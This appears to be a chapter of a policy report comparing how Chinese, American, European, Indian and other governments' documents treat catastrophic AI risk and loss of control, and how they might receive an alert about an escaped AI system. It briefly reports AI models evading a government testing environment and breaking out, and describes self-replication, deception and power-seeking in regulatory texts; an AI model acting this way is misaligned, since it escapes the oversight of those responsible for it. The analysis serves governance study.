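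In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also asked the authorities to watch both the risks inherent in AI and those that follow from its use. In 2021, an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology had published ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). Because the phrase has been in use for five years, it is unlikely to be just a reaction to the news, but it is broad enough to cover weapons, unruly chatbots and the Party's wish to stay in charge.

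Two earlier texts from the top of the Party are more relevant to emergencies. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party leadership, called for a system to supervise AI safety and listed this goal with public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation of the decision named risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not loss of human control over AI. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". If such systems exist, a foreign alert should go to them.

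Chinese officials, like American ones, often locate the danger abroad. On 13 September 2026 the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that the two countries "each see the other as the problem". This tendency could make some alerts easier to believe. If Washington reported that an American model was loose in a Chinese data centre, Chen would readily accept that the model was dangerous, though he might suspect that someone had sent it on purpose. An American claim that a Chinese model had escaped would meet more resistance, but it has been more plausible since August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment.

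### The association and its scientists

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in public at a side event of the Paris summit where Vance spoke. Its leaders present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents, found that it mainly represents China in conversations with foreigners and also advises the government, whereas the British institute tests models. In June 2025 CnAISDA had no evident staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

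The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. It uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues think this arrangement spared the government from choosing among rival groups, several of which had been bidding to become the national institute. They also suggest that one member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, may be there to speak for industry. The center has little history in AI policy and could be a counterweight to the members who care most about safety.

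Four people stand out:

- Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed statements about existential risk. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that humans were creating a far more powerful new species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council, chaired the body that wrote the norms of 2021.
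- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, though its website does not mention her.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and has warned the UN Security Council about extinction.

These people were worried about catastrophic risk before it brought any diplomatic advantage. The concern had circulated among Chinese technical experts since the late 2010s. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, to which Britain invited China despite controversy at home, gave them foreign institutions to point to, and over the next fifteen months they persuaded someone in government to back a Chinese one. It remains unclear who that was, because Fu says only that the association had government support.

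The English version of a document from its launch event calls for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version doesn't mention thresholds and calls more directly for early warning about such systems. At least one group with access to the Chinese government has therefore argued publicly, in Chinese, that scientists and governments should warn of dangerous AI systems before those systems do harm.

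It is unclear whether the association could help in an emergency. It has no power to disconnect a server, but some of its members evaluate AI models and could judge a foreign developer's log files, and a recipient government is more likely to believe its own experts than the sender's. The Beijing Academy is on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, and Singer and colleagues expect this to create further barriers to American contact with the association's members.

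### Forty-four documents side by side

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two countries' documents systematically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, which leaves less room for cherry-picking than reading famous texts one at a time. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, government orders, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own people. Researchers who read both languages read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages by the type of risk or approach to governing AI that each discussed. Two of them then rated how far the two countries agreed in each category. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material matched, "moderate" that there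 was some agreement with important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing experts, companies and the public together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; outputs nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical fixes such as watermarks; model evaluations; deliberate attempts to make systems fail; outside audits; licensing or registration |
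| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is strongest on ordinary product safety. It is rated moderate on "dangerous capabilities", the category that includes catastrophic risks, but varies widely within that category. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong agreement about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some about hacking. Concern about AI that persuades people was much greater in American documents. On autonomy, self-replication and escape from human oversight, they found some concern in Chinese documents but much wider discussion in American ones.

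The two countries could name the same danger but mean different things by it. A safety benchmark from a Chinese state think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed them under content security, with gambling and pornography, and measured whether a model produced forbidden text. The American order of 2023 focused on how much a model adds to what someone planning a poisoning could find on the internet. An alert that a model had helped someone make a nerve agent could seem like a censorship failure to one official and a weapons emergency to another. The think tank later renamed its category "bottom lines/red lines", which suggests that the two approaches were converging.

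The study reports several limits. It did not measure how consistently different researchers tagged the passages. Thirteen of the Chinese documents and three of the American ones came from companies, whose views may differ from their government's. The American half relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded within hours of taking office.

Timing matters most for comparisons of loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents five months before the first Chinese framework with a loss-of-control scenario came out, and nine months before the main American text disappeared. Repeating the exercise with national government documents from 2026 would mean comparing an American order about cyberattacks with a Chinese framework about power-seeking AI, and would probably show stronger concern about autonomy on the Chinese side. If the comparison can reverse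 within two years, official texts are a poor guide to governments' underlying beliefs, which change slowly. Changes of president and revisions by committees can explain much of the change in the texts.

### Do the texts show what governments believe?

Khanna, a senior lawmaker who follows China closely, asked American intelligence how well Xi understands catastrophic AI risk, so he evidently did not think he could learn this from Chinese documents. His doubt was reasonable, because a sentence about loss of control can get into a government framework because the leadership believes it, because diplomats want foreigners to read it, or because a few worried scientists sat on the drafting committee and nobody senior objected.

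Even a sincere text may commit its authors to very little. Both the worried and the sceptical recipient in the earlier example could have signed a sentence saying that nobody can rule out a runaway AI. The Chinese frameworks do establish that a runaway AI is officially recognised as a possible explanation for an emergency, which on Jervis's account should make an alert easier to believe.

One reason to read the Chinese texts as sincere is that the Politburo summary and the commentary on the regulator's website are written for Chinese officials, who gain nothing from a show of concern meant for foreigners. The texts have also become more specific over time. The 2024 wording would have been enough to look responsible abroad, and there was no obvious reason to add a sudden leap in intelligence if that was the aim. The guidelines on agents also create work for Chinese companies that the leadership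 badly wants to succeed. Singer and colleagues point out that a dangerous system built in a Chinese laboratory may trouble the leadership more than foreign models, which most Chinese citizens cannot reach. The party also has its own reasons to dislike software that nobody controls, since it has spent decades making sure nothing important happens without it.

In mid-2025, however, China had no binding safety rules for frontier AI and no national institute that tested whether models could escape. The evaluations it did require from companies mainly concerned politically sensitive output. Singer and colleagues judge that officials probably support the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth. The association's Chinese name also puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

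Safety language can also help Beijing look responsible while Washington talks about winning, and Singer and colleagues think it could partly fill the gap that American policy has left. In her article on the association, Fu Ying argued that problems are easier to detect in open-source models, which Chinese companies lead the world in producing, than in the closed systems of Western developers. She may well believe this, but the argument also promotes Chinese models. Chinese drafts also change for reasons that outsiders cannot see. A TC260 standard of early 2024 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and a later draft dropped the reference.

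On balance, the evidence suggests sincere concern among a group of scientists and officials who have real access to the leadership. It is much weaker evidence of what the leadership itself believes. China's lack of tough rules is weaker evidence of disbelief than it looks, because the US federal government lacks them too, even though plenty of people in Washington are plainly worried. The silence of the three companies that Khanna wrote to is even weaker evidence. A Chinese executive has many reasons not to answer an American congressman, especially one whose letter also accuses the executive's company of involvement in human rights abuses.

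American texts need the same scepticism for the opposite reason, since they may understate officials' concerns. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration before the June order, with national security officials worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks on one side. The final text reflects the winning side's position, or at least what the two sides could agree on, and the officials who lost remain in their jobs and still hold their views. The administration also tells its companies to project optimism, which gives it a reason not to publish its own worries. So the order's omission of loss of control is weak evidence that the NSA or the White House thinks it impossible.

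Taken at face value, the documents suggest that an alert about an escaped AI system would seem less strange to an official in Beijing than to one in the White House. This reverses the common assumption that Americans take the danger seriously and others do not. The prediction is weak, though, because the documents show how much attention each government pays to the risk better than they show how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Preparations would be better evidence than wording. The assessment Khanna requested could look at whether anyone in Beijing has built the monitoring and emergency systems that the Politburo asked for, and whether anyone there has practised taking a data centre offline.

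## What the European Union, India and other countries of the Global South say in their own documents

The European Union and India both list loss of control among the risks of AI in official documents. Most African, Latin American and Southeast Asian documents concentrate on access to the technology, jobs, bias and disinformation. This difference in subject does not show that their governments disagree about the risk of losing control of AI.

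### Systemic risk in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates most AI according to its use, so software that screens job applicants must meet many more requirements than a film recommender. General-purpose models, which people can put to almost any use, have their own rules, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the European market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the definition, these effects must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

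Much of this falls well short of catastrophe. For example, a model that carried the same bias into thousands of products might qualify. But the recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the Act, describe larger events, including a chain reaction that affects an entire city. They also mention unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. European legislators therefore put something close to the imagined case of the copied system into a legal text a few months before China's first framework described it.

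According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies to always assess the risks of weapons misuse, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks, which range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation. For each risk, a company estimates the likelihood and severity, decides whether the level is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is.

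The entry on loss of control lists ways the problem could start, including deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to a change of goals, and power-seeking. AI safety researchers use these terms, and some of them wrote the code. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, among them Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. It is therefore unclear whether the code reflects what European leaders believe, as it is with China's frameworks and China's leaders. But the Commission and the member states' AI Board later endorsed the code as an adequate way to comply with the Act, which suggests that agreement went beyond the drafters.

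Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it meets its duties in some other way. Meta refused to sign, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

### What a European company must report

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the two shortest deadlines are two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.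 The code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

A model that copies its own weights out of the developer's computers counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the developer in the imagined case would have up to five days to report it. The sender wants the servers off within hours, so the developer could meet its legal deadline and still tell the AI Office too late for any alert to work. The duty also does not oblige the AI Office to warn anyone else, including governments outside the Union.

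The EU's first amendment to the Act, usually called the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for the provisions on general-purpose models (Pearce 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that it expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The loss-of-control provisions and the duty to report serious incidents were therefore not delayed, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned.

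The delay does affect officials' ability to check an alert. High-risk systems include those that help run power and water supplies, and their makers will have to build in automatic record-keeping and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these systems. Until then, European officials who want to check an alert against a disturbed power grid's records can't rely on the law to ensure that those records exist.

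### Brussels and the national capitals

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the 2023 statement on extinction with approval in her annual address that September. Two months later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the underlying models and proposing codes of conduct instead. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

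France had a commercial reason to object. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, is in Paris, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, campaigned against strict rules. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, since developers of the most capable models still have binding duties. Their paper is poor evidence that they thought a catastrophe improbable, because a government can expect trouble from AI and still prefer light rules for its own companies. But the claim that risk lies in applications would be a poor basis for judging an emergency alert about an escaped model, because nobody is using that model for anything.

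France also has some capacity to check such a claim. In January 2025 it set up INESIA, a national institute that brings together existing government bodies to evaluate AI models and study risks to national security. If France received an alert, the opinion of these specialists might matter more than the president's speeches about competitiveness.

In Europe, an emergency alert would in practice go to a national government. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, and the AI Office has powers only over developers, whom it can require to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall does little about copies running on rented servers. The country where those servers are located would have to disconnect them, and its cyber agency may never have read the code of practice. The EU's texts are therefore better evidence of what officials in Brussels would believe than of how national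 governments would respond to an alert.

### Loss of control in India's guidelines

India's technology ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, headed the drafting committee, according to LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). The committee sorts AI risks into six groups: malicious use, bias, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. "Systemic" here refers to disruption of the AI supply chain through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. European officials use the term for risks from dangerous models, so they could misunderstand an Indian official who used it to mean a shortage of chips.

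The list describes loss of control in one line, as something that could disrupt public order and safety. Two other passages go further. In one, the committee warns that advanced systems may set up covert protocols or work together in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". In the other, it explains that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict, and recommends that people be able to review and override outputs at critical points. Where machines act too fast for human oversight, as in high-speed trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers.

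The committee probably had in mind failures like the trading example, in which an algorithm does its usual job badly by selling too many shares and its owner can switch it off. On Stix and colleagues' scale, this is a deviation. Chinese drafters wrote about machines that seek power and European drafters about machines that replicate, so "loss of control" covers quite different events. An Indian official who knew only the guidelines might hear "we have lost control of an AI system" and think that a company's product had malfunctioned.

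More importantly for alerts, the committee's guidelines recommend an India-specific risk assessment based on "empirical evidence of harm", and a national database of AI incidents to supply that evidence. This is sensible for deepfakes, which have already produced plenty of Indian cases, but the database will have no entries for an event that has never happened in India. An official would be wrong to treat that lack of entries as evidence of a low probability. An official who demanded evidence of harm before acting on an alert would act only after the damage that the sender was trying to prevent had begun.

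The committee does allow for unfamiliar dangers. It recommends foresight research and simulation exercises, and says that AI systems should be able to detect anomalies and give early warnings. It also wants the incident database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks, and the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) to monitor AI systems across critical sectors for weaknesses. CERT-In would therefore probably be among the first to read an emergency alert. Its staff routinely handle computer break-ins, so they would take strange traffic seriously but might well look for a human attacker.

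One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution only when all other things are equal. They rarely would be in an emergency, so the principle gives little reason to ignore an alarm, despite its name.

### The development-first argument

Much Indian writing on AI policy starts from the country's limited resources. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the annual Economic Survey, cites limits on capital, computing capacity, energy and infrastructure, and concludes that pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary. It recommends many smaller projects in particular sectors, under a single vision. Amitabh Kant, who represented India in G20 negotiations, makes a similar argument in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*.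 He would rather use AI to improve health care, education, manufacturing and cities.

Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) apply this reasoning to the risk of catastrophe. They say that because India is not yet pushing the frontier of AI, wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern than an existential threat. This is an argument about priorities, and a government that accepts it could still believe and act on an emergency alert. Being behind the frontier also doesn't keep India safe, because a model built elsewhere could escape and run on Indian servers.

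Putting development first could also make India less willing to act. As of August 2025 the government's AI programme was making 38,231 graphics processors available to start-ups, researchers and developers at subsidised rates. That is a small number for a country of India's size, and a shutdown would hurt people the government has promised to help. Under the cost-loss rule, India's cost of acting (C) would be high relative to its potential loss (L), so it might refuse a request even if it fully believed the warning.

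In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) uses India and the United Arab Emirates to argue that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most nations, although she does not think they must depend on the United States or China. A government that rents its models and cloud services from companies in the country sending an alert may find it hard to check the alert without those companies' help. It might reasonably treat the alert as weaker evidence, however likely it already thought such an emergency was.

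### Who in India takes extinction seriously

Ravindran led the work on the guidelines, which are the clearest official Indian text on loss of control, but he doubts that AI will exterminate humanity. In *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (Warrier, 2026), an interview for the news site Rediff, he says there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", because people have to make a long series of decisions before anything an AI system produces takes effect in the real world. He is a good example of a recipient who would reject a dramatically worded alert but might accept a plain one.

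His argument is strongest against extinction, which would require a great many human decisions to go wrong. It is weaker against the imagined alert, in which a system has already acted without permission. Since the OpenAI breakout of July 2026, fewer human decisions seem to be needed before a model can reach somebody else's computers than seemed necessary before.

Other Indians want their government to do more. In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), the columnist Ajay Kumar cites a warning by the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon that AI companies are gambling with people's lives, and argues that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". He proposes rules that tighten as models pass capability thresholds, modeled on biosafety levels for pathogens. He also wants officials to have delegated authority to act at once when new risks emerge, as with emergency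 approvals of medicines. Delegated authority would help with alerts whatever the government already believes about AI risk, since an official who has to wait for the cabinet may miss the deadline.

Kumar thinks India's influence in the Global South qualifies it to organise cooperation among countries outside the US-China rivalry, including shared technical verification. A government that distrusted Washington and Beijing equally might believe an alert that a laboratory in Bengaluru had verified.

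### The turn to regulation

In December 2025 the Indian government still held that it needed no general AI law. That month its press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), described the guidelines and listed bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of risk. Its examples did not include loss of control, which the guidelines cover in a separate passage. Officials and journalists who read only summaries may not know about that passage.

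On 8 October 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a change of course and promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month (Business Today, *Time has come*, 2026). According to the New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), he called safety the most important point and deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". He also listed cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and the need for new skills as priorities, and said that industry must take the primary responsibility.

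Two weeks later, at a conference in New Delhi, he said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* reports that he also wanted human oversight to cover all AI systems, and urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He didn't say what had changed his mind. Coxon's warning, which had spread around the world a few weeks earlier, may have influenced him, but he talked most about deepfakes, which had long been a concern in India. In February the government had already ordered platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours of a notice from a court or competent authority.

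That order shows that Indian authorities can demand action within hours when they recognise a danger and have a rule for it. They have no such rule for an escaped AI system, and an officer who handles deepfakes could not be expected to know how to respond to an emergency alert about one.

The consultation paper did not appear in November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry (MeitY) blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. This explanation may be an excuse. If it is true, officials had planned a paper about deepfakes, and new developments in frontier AI made their draft out of date. The published paper should show which is the case, because a ministry that had really changed its view would discuss models that act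 on their own.

### Africa, Brazil and Southeast Asia

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ministers of its member states endorsed in July 2024, is the broadest African text on AI. Its five areas of focus are using the benefits of AI, building capability, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating with others. It gives most attention to risks that African countries already face, such as biased systems, lost jobs, disinformation, and damage to African cultures and languages. Much of the strategy deals with electricity, data, skills and computing power, because without them there would be little AI to govern. The Union's Peace and Security Council has discussed AI separately, in relation to conflict. An alert would probably go to security officials, whose views the development strategy may not reflect.

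Brazil's main text is Bill 2338, which the Senate approved in December 2024. Like the European Act, it sorts AI systems by risk, and it would ban some uses, including autonomous weapons. Brazilian senators borrowed the term "systemic risk" but defined it by the effect of general-purpose models on individual and social rights. The bill would require companies to report serious security incidents, including risks to life and interruptions of critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report a risk to life even before any harm occurred, whereas the European Act usually requires a report only after harm.

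The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The risks it lists for generative AI are errors, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data and embedded bias. It also advises companies to decide how closely a person should supervise a system by weighing the probability of harm against its severity. This is close to the cost-loss rule, but the guide is written for firms buying software and considers the harm they might do to their customers. Singapore, an ASEAN member, went much further in 2025, when it brought together scientists from several countries to write the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that includes ways of keeping control of powerful systems. A regional text that ten governments must all accept is likely to be vaguer than one the most interested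 of them would write alone.

In the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, Mozambique's ambassador said that governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. He neither accepted nor dismissed the danger. Brazil's ambassador argued that AI was mainly a civilian technology and that the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, suited the subject better than the Council. A government with that view might believe an alert and still resent receiving it from one of the Council's permanent members.

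### What silence shows

Official documents from the Global South rarely deny outright that AI poses a catastrophic risk. They usually omit the subject or rank it below access, jobs and dependence on foreign firms. One can use Bayes' rule to test whether this is evidence that these governments assign a low prior to an AI catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of governments that think the danger negligible leave it out of their AI strategies, and that 60% of those that take it seriously also leave it out, because their strategies are about schools and start-ups. A dismissive government is then only 1.33 times as likely as a worried one to omit the danger. An observer who began at even odds should raise the probability that a government is dismissive from 50% to 57% after seeing the omission. The gap between the 80% and 60% figures would have to be much larger for the omission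 to be good evidence of a government's view.

There are good reasons to think the gap in belief is small. Officials in a country with no frontier developer have nobody to regulate, so their documents may omit catastrophic risk just as a landlocked country's disaster plan omits tsunamis, although its officials believe in them. Small ministries have few people to write such texts, and a government courting investors has a motive to avoid frightening them. Some officials may also see catastrophic risk as the responsibility of the countries that create it, however likely they think it is.

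Some governments may have no view on runaway AI, which is different from thinking it unlikely. An official who has considered the risk and rejected it has arguments ready, while one who has never considered it may accept the sender's account or fail to understand it. On Jervis's account, people who lack a concept need the most mental reorganisation, so the second official could be slower to act despite having no objection. If a country's documents never mention loss of control, that is therefore better evidence that it is unprepared than that it disbelieves the risk. Such a country probably has no contact point, checklist or rehearsed procedure, and the sender might mistake the resulting delay for disbelief.

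### Do the documents converge on four extreme risks?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, takes a more optimistic view of official texts. In *The Essential Convergence*, a report for a Geneva launch on 6 July 2026, it argues that governments with very different political systems are arriving at the same four risks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, summarises the case. The risks are cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control.

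The list is in substance the same as the four risks in the European code, which is good evidence that at least one major jurisdiction accepts all of them. China's TC260 framework also covers all four. Other jurisdictions cover them less consistently.

| Text | Cyberattacks | Biological or chemical weapons | Mass persuasion | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including replication and power-seeking |
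| China's TC260 framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "cognitive warfare" | Yes, including competition with humans for control |
| *India AI Governance Guidelines* | Yes | Not among the examples of risk | Yes, as disinformation and deepfakes | Yes, mainly as unpredictable behaviour |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as evading a developer's or user's control |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Marginal | Indirectly, through research on control |
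| US executive order, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

Cyberattacks appear in every row, and weapons come next. The article correctly says that almost no government dissents on weapons. India's drafters did not dissent either, but they chose examples other than weapons. A government can fail to object to an item without having thought about it, so a lack of dissent is weaker than agreement.

The article's choice of evidence also favours its conclusion. Several of the texts it relies on are company frameworks, such as those of G42 in the United Arab Emirates and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, or bills that legislators were still discussing. Governments and companies that write about frontier AI naturally discuss its dangers. The article also says that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms, which fits poorly with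 a worldwide convergence. It does not mention the African Union or ASEAN, and it mentions Brazil only as one of the countries that have passed laws.

Jurisdictions agree less on practical rules than the article suggests. The EU's threshold is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the bottom of the 10^26 to 10^27 range on which the article finds a rough consensus. The article proposes that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as in New York's law, but California normally allows 15 days and the European code allows 2 to 15 days.

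Loss of control is the weakest item on the list. The article itself describes it as the most debated and the hardest to define. Persuasion could be ranked lower because it has almost vanished from American federal documents since 2025, but officials in New Delhi, Brasília and Jakarta can all recognise a deepfake. The Indian and Chinese texts show that they have no such shared picture of a system out of control.

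The difference matters more for an alert than for a treaty, because diplomats can sign a text that each side reads in its own way, but a technician has to know what to look for on a server. Specialists are trained to confirm the other three dangers. Laboratories can identify a pathogen, cyber agencies can trace an intrusion, and forensic analysts can examine a fake video. But governments have not agreed on any test that would show a foreign official that a program is acting on its own rather than for a hidden human operator.

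## What governments have signed together

Many governments have signed joint statements about the danger of AI, but they have not agreed on a test for an AI system that acts on its own. Between 2023 and 2026, Britain, South Korea, France and India each hosted an international AI summit that ended in a joint text. The first two texts included strong language about catastrophe, and the next two included none.

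### Four summits

| Summit | Words on catastrophe or loss of control | Who endorsed the text | Who stayed out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional; "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria | No invited government publicly refused |
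| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | "Severe risks" from models able to "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria | China attended but did not sign, apparently without explaining why |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, the EU and the African Union | The United States objected to heavy regulation; Britain wanted more on national security |
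| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 88 countries and organisations at publication, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power refused |

The Bletchley signatories said frontier AI worried them most in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They mentioned both misuse and loss of control as causes of catastrophe, but said little about how a system might escape control.

The ministers in Seoul were much more specific. They recognised that a model might get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without permission. This is close to the imagined case of the system on rented servers, and the governments of Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria accepted the possibility in writing. The ministers also said they would prepare proposals for the French summit on thresholds for severe risk, the levels of danger that would be unacceptable without safeguards.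 The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Thresholds could have helped a sender decide when to issue an emergency alert, and a recipient could have checked the alert against them.

In Paris the hosts widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. The statement's main reference to the earlier safety work was a sentence praising Bletchley and Seoul.

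Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Britain refused partly because the statement had too little about danger. A government spokesman said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. The United States seems to have refused because the statement pointed towards too much control, and Vance used his speech in Paris to attack excessive regulation. It would be a mistake to count both as governments that doubt the risk.

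China's absence from the Seoul statement is even more misleading. Four months later TC260 published the framework that describes an AI copying itself and competing with humans for control, so it is very unlikely that Beijing stayed out because it found the idea absurd. India signed the Seoul text, which mentions unauthorised replication, but its own guidelines the following year gave loss of control only one line in a list of risks.

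The United States rejected the Paris declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one a year later, under the same president. The New Delhi text relies on voluntary, industry-led measures and is mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, a position that contradicts nothing in the declaration.

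It is hard to tell why the word "catastrophic" disappeared between 2023 and 2026, because several things changed in that time. Britain had chosen a small group of countries and a narrow subject. India invited many more countries and made development the theme, and 88 signatories will rarely agree on a contested sentence. American voters had also elected a president who wanted less talk of AI safety. The least likely explanation is that governments in general became less concerned about catastrophe, because the EU and China both included loss of control of AI in their own documents during the same period.

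### The United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US draft on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. The United States and China supported each other's texts, and no state asked for a vote on either. Neither text mentions catastrophe or covers military uses of AI.

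In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year. In principle such a panel could help a government that receives an alert and doubts the sender's experts, but it has no emergency role and is not set up to examine log files overnight. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, which is an objection to the UN's involvement and not a claim about the probability of an AI disaster.

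The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Its agenda, set by the resolution, covered safe and trustworthy systems, capacity-building, social and cultural effects, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source models. Loss of control would fit under human oversight but was not a separate item. The resolution also assigned two chairs to summarise the discussion, so the governments that spoke did not have to endorse a common position on risk.

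The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that often negotiates jointly with China, pressed for capacity-building in the UN talks that led to the Dialogue. Brazil has also treated AI chiefly as a civilian and developmental subject. Countries raise loss of control less often, and those that do are not mainly Western. In the Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared badly governed AI to a runaway horse and wanted people to be able to stop it at critical moments. Mozambique's ambassador raised existential risk in the same debate, while the American representative focused on human rights and governments' use of AI for censorship.

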